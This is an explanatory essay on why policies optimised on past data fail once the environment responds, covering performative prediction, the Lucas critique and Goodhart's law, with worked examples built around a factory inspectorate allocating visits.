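# When policies optimised on static data fail because the environment responds

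## Policies, static data and environments that respond

Public bodies and companies often choose the policy that would have done best on past records. That policy can fail if the people or sites it covers change their behaviour in response. Suppose an inspectorate has 2,000 factories on its register and enough staff for 400 visits a year, which it has assigned at random for ten years. Its analysts now rank the factories by the violations found in those years, and inspectors visit only the top 400. This rule does well on the old records because no other list of 400 factories accounts for more of the recorded violations. But managers near the top of the list soon learn to expect an inspector and repair their machine guards, while managers at rank 900 learn that nobody is coming. After a few years, the worst factories may be ones that are not on the list.

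A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, here which factories to visit. The *objective* is the quantity the policy-maker wants to raise or lower, such as the number of serious violations that inspectors find and stop. *Static data* are a fixed set of records that an earlier policy helped to produce. The *static optimum* is the policy that scores best on those records, assuming that the policy could not have changed them. Let D(π) be the data that the world produces while policy π is in force, and let V(π, D) be the score of π on data D. If π₀ is the old policy, the analyst picks the π that maximises V(π, D(π₀)). Once π is in force, the inspectorate's score is V(π, D(π)).

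Those two scores are sure to agree if D(π) equals D(π₀), that is, if the data would look the same under the new policy as under the old one. Analysts often assume this without saying so when they read a table of past violations as a description of the factories, although the table describes the factories under one particular inspection regime. The assumption is sometimes harmless, as with a bridge, whose steel does not corrode more slowly because the bridge is on an inspection list. But factory managers can read such a list, or guess at it from the visits they get, and may change their behaviour in response.

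### Drift, response and recording

Statisticians call an environment non-stationary when the process that generates the data changes over time. The term covers three kinds of change, and the inspectorate could face all of them in the same year.

*Outside drift* is a change that would have happened under any policy. For example, a recession cuts overtime, so workers are less tired and make fewer mistakes, and violations fall everywhere. Because the change does not depend on the policy, the inspectorate can still compare policies fairly on fresh records. It need only update its ranking more often or forecast the trend.

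A *response* is a change in the environment that the policy causes, like the repairs at the top of the list and the laxity lower down. It need not be strategic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down a small side road because it is the fastest route at that moment. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams. Newer data alone will not solve the problem, because each new ranking is based on conduct under the previous one. If the inspectorate re-ranks every year, it may move its staff to the factories that have grown lax while the ones it has just left slip back. It needs to estimate how conduct depends on the policy and use that estimate to choose a policy.

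The policy can also change what gets recorded without changing behaviour. Violations enter the database when an inspector visits, so if the inspectorate doubles its visits to one district, recorded violations there go up even if every manager behaves as before. The remedy is to change the measurement, for example by making a share of visits at random or by using injury figures from hospitals, which do not depend on where inspectors go.

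Mixing these up can lead to bad decisions. An inspectorate that mistakes a recession for a response will credit its ranking with a fall in violations that would have happened anyway. One that mistakes a rise in recorded violations for a real worsening may send still more staff to the same district. Similar confusion appears in research. According to *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024), earlier work on shifting data often treated the shift as independent of the deployed policy. A standard defence against such shifts is to pick a policy that performs well under every change below a certain size. But a response usually has a direction, in this case towards better conduct where inspectors go and worse conduct where they do not, and a method that uses the direction need not protect against every other change. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy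 for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards, also ignores the deployed policy's effect on the environment's dynamics.

### What test sets and old logs leave out

The usual safeguard against a bad model is a held-out test set. The analysts put aside a fifth of the records, build the ranking on the rest, and check whether it also picks out violations in the part they put aside. This catches a ranking that has merely memorised accidents of the data. But both parts of the data come from D(π₀). An identity in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, makes the gap plain. They write it for losses; for scores it reads

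V(π, D(π)) = V(π, D(π₀)) + [V(π, D(π)) − V(π, D(π₀))].

The test set estimates the first term on the right. The expression in brackets is the effect of the environment's response. A larger test set would make the estimate of the first term more precise, but it would not measure this effect.

*Off-policy evaluation* is a more refined tool with the same limit. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) defines it, the task is to estimate the expected outcome of a new policy from data that a different policy generated. A common method reweights the log. Each logged case i has a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, and the estimate is

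(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ,

so that actions the new policy would take more often count for more. Under the old random draw, each factory had a 0.2 chance of a visit in any year. Suppose the inspectorate considers a softer version of its ranking, with a 0.8 chance for the 400 factories with the worst records and 0.05 for the other 1,600, which again makes 400 visits. A logged visit to a bad-record factory then gets a weight of 4 and a logged visit to any other factory a weight of 0.25.

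The result is a sound estimate of how many violations inspectors would have found in those years if they had spread their visits this way and the factories had stayed the same. But every manager in the log faced a one-in-five chance of a visit, so the log contains no record of how managers behave when the chance is four in five or one in twenty. Multiplying a record by four counts the same conduct four times. It doesn't show how a manager who expects an inspector almost every year would behave.

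Logs record some reactions. If a visit makes a factory tidier the following year, and the records follow factories over time, analysts can estimate that effect and include it in the evaluation. But the logs don't record how factories react to the rule itself, including factories that no inspector visits. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) concludes that an evaluation can be accurate for each policy, or rank a set of policies correctly, and still favour the wrong replacement for the current policy once deployment changes the environment.

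Records from several past policies are better than records from one because they allow a comparison of conduct under different rules, but they are still not conclusive. Vansteenberghe (2026) describes this limit in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, a survey of how economists have estimated two coefficients central to monetary policy. Data from a single regime cannot establish that a relation would survive a change of policy. Data from several regimes can refute that claim for the changes that took place, but it remains a conjecture for changes nobody has tried.

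### From Morgenstern to Lucas

Economists first met the problem in forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would prompt economic activity that changed the outcome it described. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts. He thought the difficulty was peculiar to social events, because forecasting a natural event does not change it. *Performative Power in Science* takes from him the point that a forecast's influence depends on how many people hear it and how far they believe it and act on it. On this view, a confidential ranking of factories would provoke less response than a published one, at least until managers worked out the ranking.

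Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon gave a formal reply in 1954. Suppose a published forecast p lies between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the outcome after people have heard it. If R is continuous, the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it must equal zero for some value of p. A forecast of that value comes true even though people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* goes further and establishes that accurate prediction is always possible, and can be done efficiently, however predictions influence the data. Neither result helps the inspectorate very much, because publishing an accurate forecast of 900 injuries does not prevent them.

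The move from forecasts to policies is the subject of the best-known work in this line, Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas took aim at the large statistical models with which economists of the time compared tax and monetary policies. Such a model has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables, ε a random shock and θ a set of parameters that econometricians estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they fed two different series of x into the equation and left θ alone. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise the decisions of firms and households, and that these decisions depend on what people expect to happen, policy included. Anyone who holds θ fixed while the policy rule changes is therefore supposing that expectations about policy stay put when policy itself does not. He proposed to write the parameters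 as θ(λ), with λ describing the rule. A change of rule then acts twice, through x and through θ, and the economist's job is to estimate how θ moves with λ.

Lucas's most famous example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of high inflation to go with low unemployment. He worked with output, which moves the opposite way from unemployment. Sellers see the price in their own market but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for their product or a general rise in prices, so they treat part of any surprise as a reason to produce more. Output then exceeds its trend by s × (actual inflation − expected inflation), where s is positive. If s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for decades, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above trend, and a regression on data from those decades shows a stable trade-off. But a government that makes 4% the norm to raise output permanently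 will fail, because sellers come to expect 4%. The value of s can also change, becoming smaller as the general price level fluctuates more, because sellers can then infer less from a local price rise.

The response can also strengthen a policy's effect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed it was permanent. A firm that knows the credit will lapse has an extra reason to buy machines now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that came often and never lasted would raise investment, when it came on, about seven times as much as a permanent credit would under Hall and Jorgenson's method. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic delay to reduce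 the factor somewhat, so the figures give an order of magnitude.

Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve, partly because forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. But he argued that this success is no evidence about policies nobody has tried, and a good score on a test set has the same limitation. He accepted that some drift in the parameters, such as that from new technology, has nothing to do with expectations. He also thought that outsiders have some hope of predicting how people will react to a new rule if those people understand the rule and can see it change. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the argument for machine-learned models. A black-box model trained under one policy rule learns people's behaviour and the rule together, so it is biased under any other rule. A model that separates the two can swap in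 the new rule, provided that the behavioural part stays fixed.

### How much the shift matters in practice

Few economists dispute the logic of the Lucas critique, but they disagree about how large the effect is. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, generated artificial data from a model in which people look ahead and the central bank's rule shifts about as much as estimates suggest the Federal Reserve's had. He then fitted a purely backward-looking model to those data and found that its coefficients were very stable. He suggested that the historical changes in policy may have been too small, or the link from policy to the coefficients too weak, to make them shift much. The strength of that link depends on the economy. In the most forward-looking version of his theoretical model, the coefficient on last period's output varied by 0.28 across three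 policy rules, and by 0.42 when he doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the usual tests miss real breaks in the coefficients because they assume that random errors are equally large before and after a policy change. The policy change itself alters the size of the errors. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found breaks in simulated data and in US data around the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in the early 1980s. Vansteenberghe cites further evidence on both sides. One study found that a standard test cannot detect the problem in small samples. Another found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across policy changes than backward-looking ones, so including expectations in a model does not guarantee that it will remain stable.

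Leeper and Zha (2003) offer a practical defence, arguing that some policy interventions are modest enough for the public to take a long time to notice them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on the same reasoning but acknowledges that its method fails if people see policy depart systematically from its usual pattern. More ambitiously, McKay and Wolf (2023) show in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, in a broad family of linearised models, the measured effects of past policy surprises, including news about future policy, are enough to work out what a different rule would do. This result depends on their assumptions and requires more evidence on past surprises than most researchers have.

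The defence that a policy change is modest does not apply to the inspectorate. Some factories would go from a one-in-five chance of a visit to a certainty and the rest to no chance at all, and managers would notice. Failing to find a response in a few years of records is also weak evidence that there was none if the test had little power to detect one. The monetary evidence is compatible with small responses to small changes, and it does not generally justify assuming that there are none.

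### Measures as targets, and performative prediction

Two related laws from the 1970s describe how measures fail when they are used to make decisions. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. If the ranking counts recorded violations, for example, a manager can move down the list by hiding defects as well as by repairing them. Kehrenberg and colleagues give a milder example, in which a family buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. They also insist that the problem is wider than Goodhart's law. Their example of the jammed side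 road supports this, since no driver on it was trying to manipulate anything.

Machine learning took up the subject late, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave it a name and a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*, first released in 2020. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Another example, close to that of the inspectorate, is crime prediction, which directs police patrols that may then deter the crime. The central device is a map from each model to the distribution of data that follows its deployment, written D(π) above. Practitioners had usually treated such changes as ordinary shifts in the data and retrained their models to keep up. Perdomo and colleagues studied retraining as a process with its own dynamics, asking when it converges and whether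 it converges to a good model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with older economics, in which Morgenstern worried about one central forecast for a whole economy. Here, many individual predictions each act on one person or site, and they can change a person's recorded features as well as the outcome. The basic framework assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This excludes outside drift and any response that builds up over time, such as that of factory managers who need a year or two to learn where the inspectors go.

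## How a small response can undo a static optimum

Suppose the inspectorate sets a single number a, such as the share of its visits that go to factories with bad records. Let s be a number that describes the state of the factories, such as how many machines run without guards, and let J(a, s) be the value of policy a when the factories are in state s. The static optimum a₀ maximises J(a, s₀), where s₀ is the state that the old records describe. Once a policy has been in force for a while, the factories settle into a state s(a) that depends on it, and the inspectorate gets V(a) = J(a, s(a)). This is the earlier comparison of V(π, D(π₀)) with V(π, D(π)), with the policy and the data each reduced to one number so that ordinary calculus applies.

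### Two reasons the best policy moves

Write Jₐ for the rate at which J changes with the policy while the state stays fixed, and Jₛ for the rate at which it changes with the state while the policy stays fixed. The chain rule gives

V′(a₀) = Jₐ(a₀, s(a₀)) + Jₛ(a₀, s(a₀)) × s′(a₀).

If this slope is not zero and a₀ is not at the edge of the permitted range, some nearby policy is better than a₀.

The *stale-data term* is Jₐ(a₀, s(a₀)). The analysts chose a₀ so that Jₐ(a₀, s₀) = 0, so this term differs from zero only because the state has moved from s₀ to s(a₀) since the inspectors collected the data. Retraining on new records can remove it. Outside drift, such as a recession, adds to the same term. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) handles drift and response together by letting the map from policies to data change over time. The best policy then changes from one period to the next,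 and the paper evaluates a learner against that sequence of best policies.

The other product, Jₛ × s′(a₀), is the *influence term*. It multiplies how much the state affects J by how much the policy changes the state. Retraining ignores this term because fitting a policy to a set of records holds s constant, however recent the records are. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the formula, in which s is a distribution of data and the influence term adds up the policy's effect on each data point.

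These terms precisely define two kinds of policy. A *stable policy* is best on the data it produces itself, so its stale-data term is zero and retraining returns the same policy. A *response-aware optimum* maximises V, so the sum of its two terms is zero. The machine-learning literature calls these properties performative stability and performative optimality. As ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* points out, algorithms that only retrain ignore how the data depend on the policy, so they do not in general find the optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that analysts can check that a policy is stable using only the data it produces, but to show that it is optimal they must compare it with every other policy on the data that each of those would produce.

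Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each moment given the current situation. They show that such a policy is generally not the best one available, because it ignores how people act in anticipation of it. In one of their examples, once houses stand on a flood plain, the government's best choice is to build dams to protect them. People who know this build houses there, and the government then pays for the dams. It would have done better to ban building on the plain, or to convince people that it would not build dams.

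Their main example is the Phillips curve, and some illustrative numbers show how the two terms can pull in opposite directions. Let unemployment be 5% plus half the amount by which expected inflation exceeds actual inflation, and let the government minimise the square of inflation plus the square of unemployment. If people expect no inflation, the static optimum is 2% inflation, which should cut unemployment to 4%. But people come to expect 2%, and unemployment returns to 5%. The government optimises again and chooses 2.4%, then 2.48%, and eventually settles at 2.5%. That policy is stable, since no other rate is better while people expect 2.5%. But unemployment is 5% at any inflation rate people have come to expect, so the response-aware optimum is zero inflation. Once expectations have adjusted, the loss is 29 under the static optimum, 31.25 under the stable policy and 25 under the response-aware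 optimum.

In this case, retraining does harm. At 2% inflation, the stale-data term is +1, which favours more inflation, and the influence term is −5, which favours less. Retraining accounts only for the stale-data term, so it pushes inflation up. Kydland and Prescott report that repeated re-estimation ended at the suboptimal consistent policy in most of the cases they tried and did not settle in some others.

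### The size of the loss

A non-zero slope means that a₀ is not exactly optimal, but it does not show how much the inspectorate loses. Suppose V is smooth and has its peak at a policy â inside the permitted range. Let k be the curvature of V at the peak, that is, −V″(â). Near the peak,

V(a) ≈ V(â) − (k/2)(a − â)².

The slope of this curve at a₀ is k(â − a₀), so the distance from a₀ to the peak is V′(a₀)/k. Putting that distance into the formula gives the loss from keeping the static optimum:

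V(â) − V(a₀) ≈ V′(a₀)² / 2k.

If the response has strength ε and pattern r(a), then s(a) = s₀ + ε r(a). When ε is small, the stale-data term and the influence term are both roughly proportional to ε. The slope is therefore proportional to ε and the loss to ε², so halving ε cuts the loss to about a quarter.

A static optimum is therefore almost never exactly optimal when the environment responds, since both terms would have to be zero or cancel by coincidence. But the loss is often too small to matter. When the response is weak and the objective is smooth, the static optimum lies close to the true optimum, where the objective is nearly flat.

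Perdomo and colleagues give an example that allows an exact calculation. A coin has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. A model predicts that probability as ½ + θX, so θ is the policy, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. The slope μ describes how the feature affects the coin when there is no response, and ε describes how far the prediction itself pulls the coin. The objective is to minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average loss is the variance of the result plus the squared error in the predicted probability:

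¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Assuming ε is zero gives the static optimum, θ = μ. The stable policy is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the response-aware optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The results below are for μ = 0.2 and include the predicted and actual chances of heads for a coin with X = +1.

| Response strength | Policy | θ | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
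| 0.1 | Static optimum | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| 0.1 | Stable policy | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 |
| 0.1 | Response-aware optimum | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |
| 0.3 | Static optimum | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.186 |
| 0.3 | Stable policy | 0.286 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.168 |
| 0.3 | Response-aware optimum | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than ½ − μ, which is 0.3 here. The lower half of the table uses ε = 0.3, so it just fails this condition. The formulas still work there because the chance of heads never exceeds 1, and reaches 1 only at θ = 1. With ε = 0.29, which satisfies the condition, the three losses are 0.187, 0.171 and 0.155.

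The static optimum's loss exceeds that of the response-aware optimum by 4ε²μ²/(1 − 2ε). The extra loss is 0.002 at a response strength of 0.1, or 1% of the lowest achievable loss, and 0.036 at a strength of 0.3, or 24%. Tripling the strength multiplies the extra loss by 18, because the squared strength grows by a factor of 9 and the curvature halves. At the static optimum, the stale-data term and the influence term both equal 2εμ. Retraining removes about 69% of the extra loss at a strength of 0.1 and 49% at 0.3.

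Someone who watched only the average loss would not notice that the static optimum is no longer the best choice once it is in force. Its loss was 0.210 on the old data and falls to 0.202 when the environment responds with a strength of 0.1, because the response makes the coin more predictable.

The table also shows that the response-aware optimum is best only by the stated objective. At a strength of 0.3, it predicts heads with certainty when the chance is 85%, while the stable policy predicts the chance exactly. The exaggerated prediction scores better because it makes the coin less random. Similarly, a bank that judged its credit model purely on accuracy could improve its score with predictions that push risky borrowers into default. A policy-maker therefore needs an objective that measures something worth having before counting responses in it.

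The stable policy and the response-aware optimum differ here because the response changes how random the result is. They can coincide in other cases, such as a simplified version of an example that Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) discuss in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, where a forecast of an election margin affects turnout. Publishing a forecast θ changes the actual margin to m + εθ plus random noise, whose variance doesn't depend on the forecast. The stable forecast, m/(1 − ε), is right on average, so its mean squared error equals the variance of the noise. No forecast can have a lower error, so the stable forecast is also the response-aware optimum. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, states more generally that stable policies are optimal if the lowest achievable error is the same on the data from every policy. Retraining until the policy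 is stable then removes all the avoidable loss. Without retraining, the static forecast m, made when there was no response, is wrong by εm on average.

For more complicated objectives, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable policy lies within 2Lε/γ of every response-aware optimum, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data and γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in θ. This supports the view that retraining is good enough when responses are weak. Miller and colleagues object that L is often so large that the distance 2Lε/γ exceeds the whole range of permitted policies, so the result guarantees nothing.

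### What makes a small response costly

The loss formula depends on the slope and curvature of V, so a response that looks small can cause a large loss if something steepens the slope or flattens the peak. The formula also assumes that V is smooth, which is not always true.

**Persistence.** An effect that carries over from one period to the next can grow far beyond its size in the first. Suppose that a district without inspections gains unguarded machines each month equal to 1% of its original number of machines, and that 98% of the accumulated deterioration carries over to the following month. If x is the accumulated effect, then

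xₜ₊₁ = 0.98xₜ + 1%,

and x levels off when the 2% that fades each month equals the 1% that arrives, which happens at 1%/(1 − 0.98) = 50%. The effect is 11% after one year, 26% after three and 46% after ten. A three-month trial would show about 3%. If the approximation still held for such a large response, the loss would be 2,500 times what the first month suggests, since the response is 50 times as strong and the loss grows with its square.

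The result is also very sensitive to persistence, which is difficult to estimate from a short record. The effect levels off at 33% if 97% of it carries over each month, and at 100% if 99% does. The choice of policy also depends on the policy-maker's time horizon. An official who gives each month 10% less weight than the month before would put the average response at 1%/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.5%, and might reasonably keep a policy that someone with a longer view would reject.

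*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) suggests that the basic framework's assumption of an immediate response may be too simple, because people's response is likely to depend on their state when the model was introduced. Its example is a lender whose customers open more credit lines to improve their chances of a loan. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, make the response depend on the current state as well as on the policy. Their model covers groups that gain the information and resources to respond at different rates. In the inspectorate's case, large firms with compliance departments might adjust within months while small workshops might take years, so early data would mostly show how large firms respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes Brown and colleagues' assumed dynamics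 as geometric decay, the pattern in the calculation above. Its own framework is more general and allows the data to depend in any way on the history of policies.

For a given slope, the loss is larger when the objective is flatter, because the loss is inversely proportional to the curvature k. If the slope V′(a₀) is 0.1, the loss is 0.005 when k is 1 and 0.1 when k is 0.05, provided the permitted range contains the peak. When the objective is flat, many policies score almost equally well on the old data, so a slight response can determine which is best.

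Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the loss has no curvature. The policy θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are y = εθ, and the loss is yθ times a positive constant, here 1. Suppose ε = 0.01. If θ = 1 is in force, then y = 0.01, and the best policy on those data is θ = −1. Under that policy y = −0.01, and the best policy appears to be θ = 1 again. A response of only 1% therefore makes retraining swing between the two extremes for ever, although θ = 0 is the best policy once the response is taken into account. The loss at either extreme is only 0.01 higher than at θ = 0, but this difference is proportional to ε, whereas with ordinary curvature it would be proportional to ε². An organisation may find the swings themselves more expensive if each one means moving staff.

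**Feedback that reinforces itself.** Sometimes a response strengthens the case for more of the same policy. In the coin example, a higher θ makes the feature more informative, which justifies a still higher θ. This weakens the curvature of the true objective. Miller and colleagues show that the curvature is at least

γ − 2εβ,

where γ is the curvature of the loss on fixed data, β is the most by which the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit, and ε is again the response strength. The 2 is there because the second derivative of J(a, s(a)) includes the interaction between policy and state twice. (The result also requires that the data from a compromise between two policies be no worse, on average, than a mixture of the data from each.) In the coin example γ and β are both 2, which gives 2 − 4ε, the exact curvature of the average loss.

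Above a strength of γ/2β the guarantee fails, and Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the static optimum is the worst policy. The data are z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.6. If the old policy was θ = 0, the old data are all zero, so θ = 0 is the static optimum. It is also stable, and V has zero slope there. But the true loss is −0.1θ², so every other policy in the range does better. If θ can go up to 10, the best policy gains 10 over θ = 0, and widening the range increases the gap without limit. Even a weak response can be enough, because a large β lowers the threshold. For strengths between γ/2β and γ/β, repeated retraining leads towards this worst policy from any other starting point.

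A response that works against the policy has the opposite effect on curvature. If the coin's response is −0.3, so that predictions partly defeat themselves, the static optimum loses only 0.009 compared with the response-aware optimum, a quarter of its loss at +0.3. Cyffers and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers that sort people into a favoured and an unfavoured group. The true objective keeps a single valley however strong the response is, provided that people respond in a way that makes the task harder as the classifier becomes more accurate. Knowing the direction of a response is therefore useful even when nobody can measure its strength precisely. The policy still needs adjusting when the response works against it, because the static optimum's loss is smaller but not zero.

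Responses can also reinforce one another within a single period. If each factory that drops its standards causes another 0.8 factories, on average, to do the same, the total effect is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times, the direct effect. Interviewing individual managers about how they would react to a new rule would miss most of this effect.

The second-order formula fails if a small change in policy causes a jump in the state. Perdomo and colleagues consider a forecast θ between 0 and 1 of an outcome that is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A traffic forecast could behave this way if drivers abandon a road once the predicted chance of a jam reaches ½. The static optimum is 1 on data collected under a low forecast and 0 on data collected under a high one. Deploying either makes the outcome the opposite of the forecast, with a squared loss of 1, so no policy is stable. The response-aware optimum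 is ½, with a loss of ¼. A forecast just below ½ has almost the same loss but causes a jam.

In other cases, a small step over the threshold does great harm. Suppose factories keep a safety officer only if they expect an inspection at least once every five years. If the inspectorate cut its visits from one every four years to one every five, it would see no response, but a further cut to one every six years would lead every factory to drop its officer. The inspectorate could not predict this by extrapolating from the first cut.

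### All-or-nothing choices

So far the policy has been a number that the inspectorate can adjust by small amounts. Often it must instead choose one of several options, and the static optimum may then remain the best choice after a small response. Suppose it can adopt either surprise visits or booked audits. On the old records, surprise visits would have stopped 1,000 serious violations a year and audits 950. Managers then learn to keep inspectors waiting at the gate while staff hide the defects, so surprise visits stop fewer violations. Audits provoke no response. If the number stopped by surprise visits falls by 4%, they still stop 960 and remain the better choice. The two options are equal at a fall of 5%, which is the *break-even response*. At 7%, surprise visits stop 930 violations a year, 20 fewer than audits would.

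A smooth choice nearly always leads to some loss, which grows with the square of the response. With an all-or-nothing choice, there is no loss until the response passes the break-even point, and the loss then grows in proportion to the excess. The break-even point also depends on how managers respond to the rival policy. If they also learned to doctor the paperwork for audits, and this cut the success of audits by 2% to 931, surprise visits would stay ahead until their own success had fallen by 6.9%.

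For any rival policy b, the comparison is

V(a₀) − V(b) = [J(a₀, s₀) − J(b, s₀)] − [J(a₀, s₀) − J(a₀, s(a₀))] − [J(b, s(b)) − J(b, s₀)].

The first bracket is the margin on the old data. The formula subtracts from it what the response takes away from a₀ and what b would gain from the response to b. The static optimum remains optimal if the margin is at least the sum of these two amounts. Zhao proves a version for stable policies that does not require knowing the direction of the response. A stable policy is optimal if, on the data it produces, its margin over each rival is at least L × W, where W is the distance between the data the two policies produce and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. If no two policies produce data more than a distance B apart, a stable policy is worse than the best policy by at most L × B. These limits assume that the whole response works against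 the chosen policy, so a policy that fails the test may still be the best one.

A ranking such as the inspectorate's top 400 is a series of all-or-nothing choices. The factory at rank 3 may have a large enough margin over the factory at rank 900 to stay on the list despite a considerable response. Factories 400 and 401 have almost the same record, so nearly any response can reverse them, but it hardly matters which one gets the visit. The damage comes from factories that start with a clear margin and respond strongly enough to lose it.

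An adjustable policy can be just as robust if the static optimum lies at the edge of the permitted range. ICLR Blogposts describe a shop that can move a price up or down by up to 5 from a baseline, and whose customers buy less as the price rises. Suppose the baseline price is £10 and the shop sells 100 units. An analyst who treats demand as fixed raises the price to the limit of £15. This is still the best permitted price if each extra pound loses the shop no more than 5 sales, because revenue then keeps rising with price up to the limit. If each extra pound loses more than about 6.7 sales, charging £15 brings in less than staying at £10. At 8 lost sales per pound, the shop makes £900 at £15, compared with £1,000 at £10 and £1,012.50 at the best price of £11.25.

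### When the static optimum survives

The static optimum certainly remains optimal if the state is the same under every policy being considered, as with the steel of the bridge, and has not drifted since the inspectors collected the data. It also remains optimal if the state changes but the ranking of the policies does not. For example, if factories tidy up because an inspectorate exists, whichever rule it follows, and violations fall by a tenth everywhere, the old ranking is still right.

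A response is also harmless if it changes something that affects neither the objective directly nor the benefits of each policy. An inspectorate that cares only about injuries can ignore managers who respond to visits by repainting the canteen. Kydland and Prescott give the same two conditions for their consistent policy, which is optimal only if it does not affect people's earlier decisions or if those decisions have no net effect on the objective. These conditions are not enough for a static optimum, because its data may also be out of date.

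When the response affects the objective, an all-or-nothing choice remains optimal if its margin on the old data exceeds the relative change that the response causes. A policy at the edge of its range still beats nearby alternatives if V still slopes towards that edge. An adjustable policy inside its range will rarely remain exactly optimal, but it may be good enough if V′(a₀)²/2k is smaller than the cost of finding and introducing a better one. That calculation must use the long-run response, including persistence, and is reliable only where V is smooth and has no tipping point between a₀ and the policies being compared with it.

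None of these local checks can rule out a much better policy further away. In Miller and colleagues' example, the slope at the static optimum is exactly zero and every other policy is better. Checking the curvature as well would reveal the problem in that case, but not in one where V has two peaks and the static optimum is at the lower one. To rule that out, analysts need to know something about s(a) for policies very different from the current one, such as leaving a whole district without visits for several years.

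## Allocating inspectors when incident rates react

Suppose one inspector covers two sites and can visit only one each week. Site A averages 1.0 incidents a week and site B averages 0.9. The inspector catches every incident at the site she visits and none at the other. Based on past records, the best policy is always to visit A, because she would then miss 0.9 incidents a week, compared with 1.0 if she always visited B.

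Now suppose incident rates respond to inspections. A visit lowers a site's rate by 1% from the following week, and a week without a visit raises it by 1%. The changes accumulate and never fade.

### Two sites over a year

The table compares three policies over 52 weeks.

| Policy | Incidents missed if rates stay fixed | Incidents missed if rates respond | Weekly rates at the end if they respond |
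|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | 46.8 | 61.0 | A 0.59, B 1.51 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 49.4 | 49.1 | A 1.00, B 0.90 |
| Visit whichever site is currently worse | 46.8 | 48.9 | A 0.94, B 0.95 |

If rates stay fixed, always visiting A misses 0.9 incidents a week, for a total of 46.8 over 52 weeks. Alternating misses 0.9 in half the weeks and 1.0 in the other half, for a total of 49.4. The third policy never leaves A, so it also misses 46.8.

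If rates respond, B's rate under "always A" grows like a debt at compound interest. The inspector misses 0.9 incidents in the first week, 0.909 in the second and 1.495 in the last. The total is

0.9 × (1.01⁵² − 1)/0.01 = 61.0.

If the inspector alternates between the sites, each site's rate falls by 1% one week and rises by 1% the next. These changes almost cancel, since 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999. The inspector misses 0.9 incidents at B in the first week and 0.99 at A in the second. Later fortnights are almost identical, so the total over 26 fortnights is 49.1 missed incidents.

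The two policies lead to nearly the same number of incidents, about 102 under "always A" and 99 under alternation. But the inspector catches only 41 under "always A", compared with 50 under alternation, because she spends the whole year at a site with fewer and fewer incidents.

"Always A" misses fewer incidents at first. B's rate doesn't exceed 0.945, the average number of incidents missed per week under alternation, until week 6, and the early advantage takes several more weeks to disappear. After ten weeks "always A" has missed 9.42 incidents and alternation 9.45, so a ten-week trial would have led to the wrong choice of policy. In week 11 the totals become 10.41 and 10.35, and alternation stays ahead from then on.

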